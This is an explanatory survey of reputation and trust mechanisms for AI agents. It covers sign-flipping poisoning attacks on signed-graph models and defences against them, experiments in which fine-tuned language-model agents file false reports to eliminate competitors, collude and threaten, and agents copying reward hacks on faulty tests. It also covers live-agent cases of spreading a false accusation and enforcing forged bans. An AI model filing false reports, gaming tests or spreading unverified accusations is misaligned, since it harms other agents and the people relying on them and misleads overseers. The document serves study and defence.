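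The equations don't protect an agent whose accusers outnumber its honest raters. If three honest customers rate D at 1, six colluders rate it at −1, and none of them has rated anyone else, D's goodness is −0.33, the plain average of the nine ratings. The colluders get a fairness of 0.67 and the honest customers only 0.33. If each of the nine has also given nine other ratings that perfectly match their targets' goodness, D's goodness is still −0.33, and fairness rises to 0.97 for the colluders and 0.93 for the honest customers.

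An attacker can harm a target directly, by giving it a bad rating, or indirectly, by contradicting the other ratings of a rater that praised it. That rater then looks unfair, and its praise counts for less. *On Manipulating Weight Predictions in Signed Weighted Networks* (2023) works through both attacks in a network of a few nodes. In the direct attack, a new node's rating of −1 lowers the target's goodness to 0.4. The indirect attack cuts one rater's fairness from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the target's goodness to 0.83. This does less damage, but the target never receives a negative rating that it could dispute.

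**REV2.** Kumar, Hooi and colleagues (2018), in *REV2*, added a reliability score R for each rating, because honest people sometimes give odd ratings and fraudsters sometimes give accurate ones as camouflage. With its two parts weighted equally, the basic version is

R(u, p) = ½ × F(u) + ½ × (1 − |w(u, p) − G(p)| / 2)

F(u) is the average reliability of u's ratings, and G(p) is the average of p's ratings after multiplying each by its reliability. In the paper's example, six users rate three products, and one user always disagrees with the rest. The dissenter's fairness falls from 1 to 0.22, while the others end at 0.86. For D and the six colluders who rated nobody else, these equations give the same scores as the earlier method.

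The full version also pulls the scores of users with few ratings towards the average and penalises suspicious behaviour, such as rating many products within minutes. On Bitcoin-Alpha, these two additions raised the AUC from 0.71, using ratings alone, to 0.88. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random fraudster as more suspicious than a random honest user, so guessing scores 0.5.) Across five datasets, the full version scored between 0.85 and 0.90 when it could learn from labelled examples. An AI agent could easily avoid the penalty for rapid rating by spreading out its reports.

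Investigators at Flipkart, an Indian online marketplace, reviewed the 150 users that REV2 ranked as most unfair and confirmed 127 as fraudulent, including all of the top 80. Automatically banning all 150 would have removed 23 users whom the investigators did not confirm as fraudulent.

The labels in the Bitcoin data are much weaker evidence. Kumar and colleagues applied the label "honest" to the platform's founder and the users the founder rated highly, and "fraudulent" to anyone this group uniformly gave very low ratings. On Bitcoin-OTC, a similar platform, the two labels cover only 6.5 per cent of users. If the founder's circle had falsely accused someone, calling that person a fraud would have raised REV2's measured accuracy.

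### The balance attack

Other methods learn from data how to predict a link's sign. A signed graph neural network represents each agent as a list of numbers, calculated from the lists of the agents linked to it, and predicts a link's sign from the two agents' lists. SGCN, an early design, keeps two lists per agent. Information from friends' friends and enemies' enemies goes into one, and information from friends' enemies and enemies' friends goes into the other. SGCN follows balance theory, including the rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend, which failed on the recorded networks.

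Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Attacks against Signed Graph Analysis via Balance Poisoning*, used this dependence on balance as the basis for an attack. Their attacker sees the links and signs in the training data but knows nothing about the model. It can flip a limited share of the signs, and tries to make as few triangles as possible balanced. If A is the matrix of signs and |A| is the same matrix with every sign positive, the share of balanced triangles is

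[Tr(A³) + Tr(|A|³)] / [2 × Tr(|A|³)]

Here Tr(|A|³) counts all triangles and Tr(A³) counts the balanced ones minus the unbalanced ones, with every triangle counted six times in both. Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard, so the attack repeatedly picks the links whose signs seem to matter most. Flipping a link that belongs to 40 balanced triangles unbalances all 40.

The tests used Bitcoin-Alpha, Bitcoin-OTC, Slashdot and Epinions, where 85 to 90 per cent of triangles were balanced at first. Flipping 20 per cent of signs at random reduced the share of balanced triangles to about 65 per cent. The balance attack reduced it to between 35 and 55 per cent by flipping 5 per cent of signs, and to about 10 per cent by flipping 20 per cent.

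The balance attack also worsened predictions, even for RSGNN, a model designed to tolerate random errors. On Bitcoin-Alpha, RSGNN's accuracy fell from 88 to 76 per cent when the attack flipped 5 per cent of signs, and to 83 per cent when the same number were flipped at random. With 20 per cent of signs flipped, accuracy was 63 per cent under the attack and 68 per cent under random flips. However, nearly 94 per cent of the links in this network are positive, so always predicting trust would have been more accurate than RSGNN even without an attack. Macro-F1, a measure that gives trust and distrust equal importance, fell from 0.68 to 0.46 at the largest attack budget, slightly below the score of about 0.48 for always predicting trust.

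Flipping 20 per cent of the signs on Bitcoin-Alpha would involve many false accusations. The network has far fewer distrust links than the attack flips, so at least two thirds of the flips must turn trust into distrust. The attacker can also choose links anywhere in the network. In a real marketplace, an agent can change only its own reports, so the attacker would need to control many established agents or the database itself.

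### Why restoring balance doesn't restore the truth

In *Adversarial Robustness of Link Sign Prediction in Signed Graphs*, Zhou, Ai and colleagues (2024) found that defending against an attack by flipping signs until most triangles are balanced usually made predictions worse. After the attack had flipped 20 per cent of signs on Bitcoin-Alpha, this repair raised the share of balanced triangles from 11 to 96 per cent. But the share of signs that matched the original data fell from 80 to 64 per cent, and SGCN's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.62.

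Suppose A, B and D all trust one another and an attacker turns the link between A and D into distrust. Flipping any one of the three links restores balance, but only flipping the link between A and D undoes the attack. Flipping either of the others leaves the false distrust in place and adds more. A marketplace that repaired its records by restoring balance could spread an accusation against D to another agent's record.

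Zhou and colleagues' own defence, BA-SGCL, creates a second version of the attacked network with more balanced triangles, without trying to recover the original signs. It then trains a model to represent each agent similarly in both versions while also predicting the known signs. The table shows AUC before and after a balance attack on 20 per cent of signs. AUC here is the probability that a model ranks a random trust link above a random distrust link.

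| Dataset | SGCN, no attack | SGCN, attacked | BA-SGCL, no attack | BA-SGCL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Slashdot | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Epinions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

BA-SGCL had the highest AUC of the ten models both with and without an attack. Its defence mostly gives it a higher AUC to start from. Under attack, it lost 0.147 on Bitcoin-Alpha, as much as SGCN, which has no defence, and its loss was clearly smaller than SGCN's only on Slashdot. Zhou and colleagues describe the degradation as minimal, which these figures don't support. Under FlipAttack, which is also designed to keep its changes inconspicuous, BA-SGCL's AUC fell further, from 0.89 to 0.67 on Bitcoin-Alpha.

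### Attacks and defences since 2025

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations*, explain mathematically why flipping a sign is so effective. In the simplest signed model, an agent's representation is the sum of the features of the agents it trusts minus those of the agents it distrusts. Deleting a trust link removes one partner's features from the sum, but turning the link into distrust also subtracts them, so the sum changes twice as much. They measure damage by the square of the change, so a flip counts as four times as damaging as a deletion. Flips in the same direction also reinforce one another if they involve the same agent and its partners on those links have similar features. This would happen if a group of similar customers all turned against D.

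Their attack chooses the changes that should disturb the representations most. When allowed to change 5 per cent of the links in Bitcoin data, it changed the representations by 30 per cent in the simplest model but lowered AUC by only 0.013. Random changes lowered AUC by 0.007. The drop may have been small partly because the predictor had learned from clean data and stayed fixed during the attack, whereas the balance attack puts false signs in the training data. If that explains the difference, a marketplace that regularly retrains its model on new reports would be more exposed than one that doesn't.

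On an artificial network with two communities, the attack tended to add trust within communities and distrust between them. These additions make the network more balanced, so a defence that detects attacks by a loss of balance would miss this one. Zhang and Zhang leave defences to future work.

Other recent work tests attacks closer to slandering collusion. *CAT* (2025), which predicts trust in networks that change over time, tests an attack in which colluders give chosen targets bad ratings, and treats this as more disruptive than false praise. *TCHG* (2026) repeats these tests on Epinions, adding false links equal to between 5 and 20 per cent of the original ones. Its model was more accurate under attack than the other models, but its relative losses were not consistently smaller. The false accusations were especially damaging when there was little past evidence about the agents involved.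 Newcomers are therefore the hardest agents for learned models to protect, and a single complaint can also exclude them under a strict limit.

*When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (2026) tested fraud detectors against fraudsters who disguised their own features. Detectors that also used links between accounts held up better than those that didn't, as long as the links were hard to change. In a market of AI agents, a link that requires a paid job would offer more of this protection than one that anyone can create by filing a report, which would offer little.

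### Scripted attackers and recorded signs

Most of the attackers in these experiments follow a fixed script. In *DGTEN* (2025), which evaluates trust over time, the bad-mouthing attack gives false negative ratings to 10 per cent of the "good" agents. A variant attacks in one period and pauses in the next. *CAT* includes an attack tailored to its own model. But none of these attackers targets a particular rival and changes tactics after seeing how the defence responds.

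The scripts also use recorded opinions to determine which agents a defence should protect. In *DGTEN*, a "good" agent is one that receives more trust than distrust. If rivals had slandered an honest agent before the data was collected, the script would class it as bad. The script would then never use it as a victim in the bad-mouthing test, and might use it in the false-praise test, where a defence would be rewarded for keeping the agent's score low.

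Average accuracy can also hide serious harm to one agent. The Bitcoin-Alpha tests hold back about 4,800 links for prediction. If an attack made a model wrongly predict distrust on all ten of D's links in that set, D might lose all its business, but the model's overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

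## Experiments in which language-model agents report one another

Unlike scripted attackers, language-model agents choose whom to report, and some lie without being told to. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied such agents in simulated environments where a report could remove a competitor.

### Three competitive environments

| Environment | What an agent does each round | What it earns | Source of the rules |
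|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Posts an advertisement for its product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Answers the same request as a random opponent | A point if most of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishery | Chooses how many fish to take from a shared lake | The fish it catches, until the stock collapses | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

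Agents could report any number of others in a round, with a reason for each report. They later saw which agents the system had removed, but not who had reported them. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. Half the agents in each population were bad. Simulations ran for up to 15 rounds, with 8 random seeds for each setting.

Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a language model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fishing. The good agents in those runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, prompts made the agents bad. The mildest prompt told them to win at any cost, a stronger one hinted that they could use the rules to eliminate competitors, and the strongest told them to eliminate competitors with false reports.

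### Who filed false reports

Ye and Steinhardt first tried a system that removed any agent as soon as another agent reported it. On social media and in the chatbot competition, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly false reports. Their training had not covered reporting, but some reasoned openly about its advantages. One decided to report the seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

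In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what a reporter gains. On social media, removing any competitor frees up votes, whether or not it broke a rule. In the fishery, an agent that takes too many fish shrinks the stock everyone depends on, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offender. If they are right, a marketplace can judge a complaint partly by who stands to gain from it. For example, C's complaint about D would deserve less weight if C also sold data cleaning.

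Agents prompted only to win at any cost filed far more false reports in the fishery than the fine-tuned agents did, and the system removed most of the agents within three rounds. In the other two environments, they matched the fine-tuned agents' rate of false reports only when the prompt also hinted at abuse. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the fine-tuned agents adapted to their surroundings, while the prompted agents followed their instructions everywhere.

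The pattern held for a second base model, GPT-OSS-120B. Adding more competitors did not noticeably change the rate of false reports. A few fine-tuned agents did more than use the reporting tool themselves. Some asked other agents to report a third one, and some in the fishery threatened to report competitors. Collusion to slander an agent can therefore begin with a private message, even if no operator planned it.

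The counts of false reports are probably somewhat too high. A report counted as false if a language-model judge had not flagged its target for breaking a rule, so accurate reports against violators the judge missed were counted as false. When Ye and Steinhardt compared this judge with a more expensive one, it had caught only 76 to 80 per cent of the violators that the expensive judge found.

### Five ways to act on a report

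Ye and Steinhardt compared the original system, which they call Naive, with four alternatives.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the target |
| Checked | A small language model acts as verifier, and the system removes the target if the verifier confirms the report |
| Backfire | The same as Checked, but the system removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report |
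| RepVote | The verifier checks the target only when the reports against it carry enough weight |
| EscRepVote | The same as RepVote, but each false report costs the reporter more than the one before |

The weight of a report in RepVote is the reporter's reliability, r. If the verifier has confirmed v of the agent's past reports and rejected f of them, then

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

An agent with no record starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds its sender's reliability to a running total for the target. When the total reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the target's last three rounds of activity, the total resets to zero, and each agent that reported the target gains or loses reliability. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check.

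EscRepVote replaces f with a penalty that grows with each false report:

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Ye and Steinhardt set k to 3. The table shows what happens to an agent whose reports are all false.

| False reports | Reliability in RepVote | Reliability in EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

After three false reports each, two such agents can still trigger a check together in RepVote, but in EscRepVote it takes seven.

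An accuser's reliability determines only whether a check takes place. The verifier decides whether the target stays, so colluders can't remove D by outnumbering its honest customers, as they could with a statistical filter. They need the verifier to make a mistake, and each repeated report that leads to a check gives them another chance of one. If the verifier wrongly condemned an honest agent in 5 per cent of checks, and its errors were independent, the agent would have a 40 per cent chance of being removed within ten checks. Ignoring unreliable accusers protects honest agents by reducing the number of checks.

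The growing penalty is meant to stop agents from keeping a good record by mixing false reports with true ones. Suppose an agent files 300 reports and wants to keep its reliability at 2/3 or more throughout. In RepVote, 100 of the reports can be false. If each false report counted three times as much as a true one, with no further growth in the penalty, 42 could be false. In EscRepVote, the limit is 9. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the EscRepVote limit rises only with the square root of the number of reports, while the other two limits rise in proportion to that number.

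This protection also penalises honest agents. After one rejected report, an agent needs six confirmed ones before its report alone triggers a check again. Reliability in EscRepVote also falls towards zero for any agent with a constant error rate, however small. An honest agent that gets 5 per cent of its reports wrong would have a reliability of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The simulations were too short for this to matter, but in a permanent marketplace the most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence unless old mistakes stopped counting.

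### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents it had removed after each round. They plotted one share against the other and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. Bold marks the best score in each row.

| Environment | How the agents became bad | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
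|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Fine-tuning | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media | Hint about abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuning | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
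| Chatbots | Hint about abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuning | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery | Hint about abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

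EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first more often, in five settings, all with agents whose prompts encouraged abuse. Such agents file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. But it also removes honest agents for a single mistaken report, or for an accurate report that the verifier wrongly rejects. Against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot competition, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than chance. EscRepVote, which never removes an agent for reporting, would be safer for platform operators who don't know what kind of bad agents they will face.

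Checking reports, even with a very small model, produced much of the improvement. Checked beat Naive in 11 of the 12 settings and matched it in the other, and it had the best score in two settings. EscRepVote used the verifier less than Checked in 8 settings, but in the worst case it used it 71 per cent more.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of k, they ran the standard version again with four seeds instead of eight. Its score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 against fine-tuned agents on social media and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 against chatbots told to win.

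The measure also doesn't show how many agents a mechanism removes. A mechanism that steadily caught 30 per cent of violators while wrongly removing 10 per cent of compliant agents would score 3, as would one that caught 60 per cent while wrongly removing 20 per cent. The advertising rules don't forbid false reports, so removing an agent that advertised honestly but falsely reported its rivals would count as an error, which may make Backfire look worse than it was.

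Because the populations were fixed, no agent could whitewash its record by returning under a new name. In EscRepVote, doing so could raise the reliability of an accuser with three false reports from 0.10 to 0.67. A party with many Sybil identities could use a fresh one for each false report, and every report would trigger a check.

Removal was the only penalty, so every mistake by the verifier ended an agent's participation. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspension or reduced visibility as milder penalties, which would make mistakes less harmful but also weaken the deterrent. They also acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target the verifier. The verifier reads the reporter's reason, which a false accuser could write to mislead it, and the accused agent has no chance to reply.

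### Trusted agents that turn

Reliability scores are based on the assumption that an agent's past reports help predict whether its next one will be true. In EscRepVote, an agent with ten confirmed reports has a reliability of 0.92 and can then file two false reports that each trigger a check without support from anyone else. In RepVote, it can file six such reports.

In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in multi-agent debate, where several language-model agents answer the same question and a rule combines their answers. In their example, ten agents have to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If votes are weighted by past performance, and each malicious agent has three times the weight of an honest one, the wrong answer wins nine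 to seven.

Their method, MiniRep, also examines the current answers before combining them. It lowers an agent's weight if its answer disagrees with the others, if a small language model labels the answer wrong, or if the answer shows signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. Then it combines the answers of seven of the ten agents and updates every agent's record.

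On competition mathematics, MiniRep got 62.0 per cent of answers right under attack, averaged over 112 combinations of attacks and agents. The best of seven other methods, a beta reputation system, got 54.4 per cent. But MiniRep had nearly the same lead without an attack, with 66.8 per cent against 59.3 per cent for a simple majority vote. Most of its advantage therefore came from recognising wrong answers in general. The other methods learned about the quality of an answer only after the task, so the comparison shows the value of checking current work more than that of a better reputation formula.

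The methods scored closer together against agents that built up a good record before attacking. In eight such tests on programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three tasks out of 100. Zhang and colleagues replayed stored answers with no rounds of debate, so the malicious agents had no chance to persuade the others.

An accusation is usually harder to check than an answer to an equation. A system can compare ten agents' answers to the same problem, but C may be the only agent that knows whether D cheated it. The limit on agents with the same underlying model is easier to adapt to accusations. Five complaints about D from copies of one model may all come from the same misjudgement. To apply the limit, a marketplace has to know which model each agent runs on, and agents in an open network could lie about that.

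### Gossip without a verifier

Platforms can't check every report, and agents may also warn one another directly. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether such gossip can keep agents honest. In their main game, a donor can give up a small amount so that another agent gains a larger one. The same two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. It can only send a public message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

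In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation if agents care enough about the future. If a donation costs c and gives the recipient b, agents must value the next round at least c/b times as much as the current one. Universal selfishness is also stable, for example if nobody believes the gossip. In the experiments, six of the eight language models never donated without gossip. With gossip, all eight donated in 60 to 100 per cent of cases.

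The agents gradually stopped donating to one that always kept its money. Zhu and colleagues also added two colluders that never donated, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders, apparently because they compared the gossip with their own experience. But an average can't show whether a falsely criticised agent lost donations, and two colluders are a small group. Zhu and colleagues warn that such systems could help people defame and unfairly exclude others.

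When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a single positive or negative signal, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the signals meant. Several language models did worse even with the convention. Most mathematical models of distrust use only such signals, sometimes with a number for strength. A message such as "D missed the deadline but returned my payment" would give the recipient more information for judging D, but a liar could also use the added detail to be more persuasive.

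Gossip added much less in an earlier experiment. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) let 20 agents rate their partners, gossip about them and cut links with them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, the agents cooperated 93 per cent of the time with the full system, 90 per cent without gossip, and 9 per cent with neither ratings nor gossip. The agents isolated those with low reputations, but mostly because of their own experience. In another scenario, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, so few warnings circulated.

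More information about reputations can even do harm. *CoopEval* (2026) found that language models cooperated less when they learned about their partners' reputations than when they played the same partner repeatedly. Telling them more about a partner's past than its own recent actions made things slightly worse. The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. A marketplace of such agents would reward whitewashing, because an agent that took a new name would receive more cooperation than one with a good record.

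### Believing the accuser

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how an accusation changes an agent's beliefs. They used Werewolf, a game in which most players are villagers and a few are secretly wolves that try to mislead them. They collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused it outright. They asked 40 versions of open-weight models, playing as villagers, to rate their suspicion of the accuser and the accused before and after each message, on a scale from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a wolf).

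| Direct accusation by | Change in suspicion of the accused | Change in suspicion of the accuser |
|---|---|---|
| A villager | +0.98 | −0.51 |
| A wolf | +0.74 | −0.34 |

An accusation thus made the accuser look more trustworthy, even when the accuser was a wolf. In the Borgs model, accusing another agent leaves the accuser's score unchanged. If language models trust accusers more, false accusations benefit the accuser in a way the model does not capture, and each one makes the next more convincing.

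When the models already trusted the accuser, messages from villagers (0.94) and wolves (0.96) had nearly the same effect on the accused. An observer that can't tell a wolf from a villager has to treat them alike, so this isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. Larger models made better use of distrust. When a wolf they already distrusted accused someone, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the accuser, while the smallest models still moved in the direction the wolf wanted.

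Accusations are central to Werewolf, so its players may believe them more readily than agents in a marketplace would. Yang and colleagues also didn't test the leading proprietary models.

A false story about an agent can consist entirely of true statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, arranged true fragments of news so that they suggested a rumour without stating it. For example, agents read that a police officer was present when an attack began and that the officer later died, and they concluded that the officer was the first victim. Across 1,090 rumours about public events, 12 of 14 models accepted the suggested conclusion more than 65 per cent of the time.

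Asking more agents didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues had five agents read the same posts independently, then took a majority vote or had another model review their conclusions, but acceptance stayed above 50 per cent. The agents agreed because they had read the same misleading selection of posts, so their agreement added no evidence. Someone could similarly build a case against D by truthfully reporting that D had access to a dataset on Monday and that errors appeared on Tuesday. A verifier that checked each statement separately would confirm both, though neither shows that D caused the errors.

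A monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the rumour improved the agents' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. For complaints between agents, an equivalent monitor would check whether any single record shows that D caused the errors.

Accused agents can also make themselves look guilty. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which an agent does its work correctly and is then falsely accused. The agent cannot reach the evidence that would clear it, so it should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. According to the paper's subtitle, agents damage correct work when falsely accused. An apology followed by a harmful "repair" would look like proof of guilt to anyone who later examined the record. A verifier should therefore examine the work as it was before the accusation and give little weight to a confession.

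### Suspicion by association

Distrust can also spread without any accusation, if agents avoid those who work with a known cheat. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often a cheat's associates also cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this among agents that solved programming problems. One test for each problem was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An agent could report the fault, accept the failure, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

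Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

A cheating neighbour is therefore a good reason to check an agent but a poor reason to exclude it, because 56 per cent of the agents with such a neighbour followed the rule. At that rate, a marketplace that excluded all six neighbours of a known cheat would remove two or three cheats and three or four honest agents.

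The mistakes would multiply if the marketplace then treated the excluded agents as cheats and excluded their neighbours too. In Vaid's clustered networks, where the agents formed a regular grid, this rule would exclude 19 agents after two steps and 37 after three, counting the original cheat. Many of them would have no neighbour who had cheated, and such agents cheated only 2 per cent of the time. The figures support letting suspicion spread only one step from a verified cheat.

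Spreading suspicion even one step from a cheat may be too much in other settings. Neighbours in Vaid's networks saw each other's code, so a cheat showed them that cheating was possible and how to do it. An agent that only bought a service from a cheat would have learned much less. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, although the networks again contained a planted cheat.

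The underlying model also mattered. The network experiments all used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Suspecting Claude because of its teammates would have been wrong in every case. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

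Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat pass the tests, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. The history that matters for trusting an agent may therefore be what is in its current memory, rather than what it did in the past under the same identity. A record attached to a name would still count against an agent after its operator had cleared that memory.

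Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating considerably. After three rounds in the networks, 30 per cent of agents cheated when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent when they posted warnings. In teams with one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat carried no label.

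Showing agents a cheat was risky even when the system had caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the shared record cheated anyway. A detailed public complaint could also spread misbehaviour by showing other agents how it works. The successful warnings named the faulty test and the rule, and didn't need to name an agent. Such a warning can't slander anyone or start an exclusion cascade, but it doesn't help A decide whether to hire D.

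## What has happened in live agent communities and registries

Agents that communicate for weeks over ordinary email and chat also warn one another, even without a reporting system or a verifier. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents long-term memory, email accounts and access to Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

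### A true warning and a false alarm

One researcher separately asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Later their owner reminded them to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned it that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us". The pattern was a friendly research conversation, then a request to list directories, then a request to move files. Mira asked the owner how cautious it should be, and decided to refuse further requests of this kind from that researcher.

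Nobody had told the agents to share warnings. Doug's warning was correct, since the researcher was testing them, and it described requests that Mira had also received, so Mira could compare them with its own experience. Mira's response was narrow, because it didn't cut off all contact. But Mira had already moved the file before the warning came, and the case ends with the agreement, so it doesn't show whether Mira kept to it.

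Shapira and colleagues found this behaviour encouraging but potentially risky. After the two weeks, they tested whether an agent would spread a false warning too. A researcher posed as the owner of another agent, Ash, and told it that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. The researcher told Ash to email all its contacts and ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and tried to post on Moltbook, but an unrelated account suspension blocked the post. Moltbook had registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, so a post there could have spread the accusation much further.

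The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the accusation probably hurt no real person. Several people wrote within minutes to ask about Ash's message. The published account describes only people's reactions, so it doesn't show whether other agents would have believed or repeated the accusation.

The true and false messages both came through ordinary communication channels, so the channel gave no indication of which was true. Doug had first-hand evidence, while Ash had only the word of someone it took for its owner, and that apparent authority seems to have mattered. In another test, an agent refused to publish a fake emergency notice on Moltbook, even though the researcher claimed to be running an authorised security test. The models may also have mattered, since Ash ran on Kimi K2.5 and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

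Ash also excluded people because of a forged record. A researcher persuaded it to follow a "constitution" that outsiders could edit, then added a table of banned members and their alleged offences, such as violence. When the researcher asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the chat server. Ash had also shared the document with another agent without being asked, so one false record could have led several agents to exclude the same people.

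Agents can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true warning. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected this false claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly stolen, and then treated each other's agreement as extra confirmation. If someone really had stolen the account, the thief could have given the same answer.

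A single example shows that an agent can spread a false accusation, but not how often agents do so. The researchers chose what to try and didn't document every failed attempt. Several of them had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Estimating how common a problem is requires records of many agents, which public registries provide.

### ERC-8004 and its three registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and storing feedback about them on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* to help agents from different organisations find and assess one another. It went live on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, in January 2026. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

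The standard defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer can acquire an agent's record along with its identity.
- The reputation registry stores feedback.
- The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or provide a cryptographic proof that the agent did the work.

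The validation registry could serve as a verifier, but it has hardly been used. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) found that it had no meaningful content. Customers can publish complaints about an agent, but the standard's own system for checking the agent's work isn't yet available.

If C complained about D's data cleaning, the feedback record might look like this:

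| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | D's registration number |
| Reviewer | C's blockchain address |
| Value | 20 |
| Two tags, which the reviewer chooses freely | "quality", "data-cleaning" |
| Link to a file with further details (optional) | The task and a proof of payment |
| Revoked | No |

The registry offers a function that averages the values from whichever reviewers an agent selects, and it doesn't calculate an official score. A could get a personalised score by counting only feedback from B and C, for example. Counting every reviewer would invite Sybil attacks, according to the specification. But choosing reviewers requires knowing whom to trust. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that registered agents rarely rate one another, so methods that pass trust or distrust along chains of agents would have few chains to follow.

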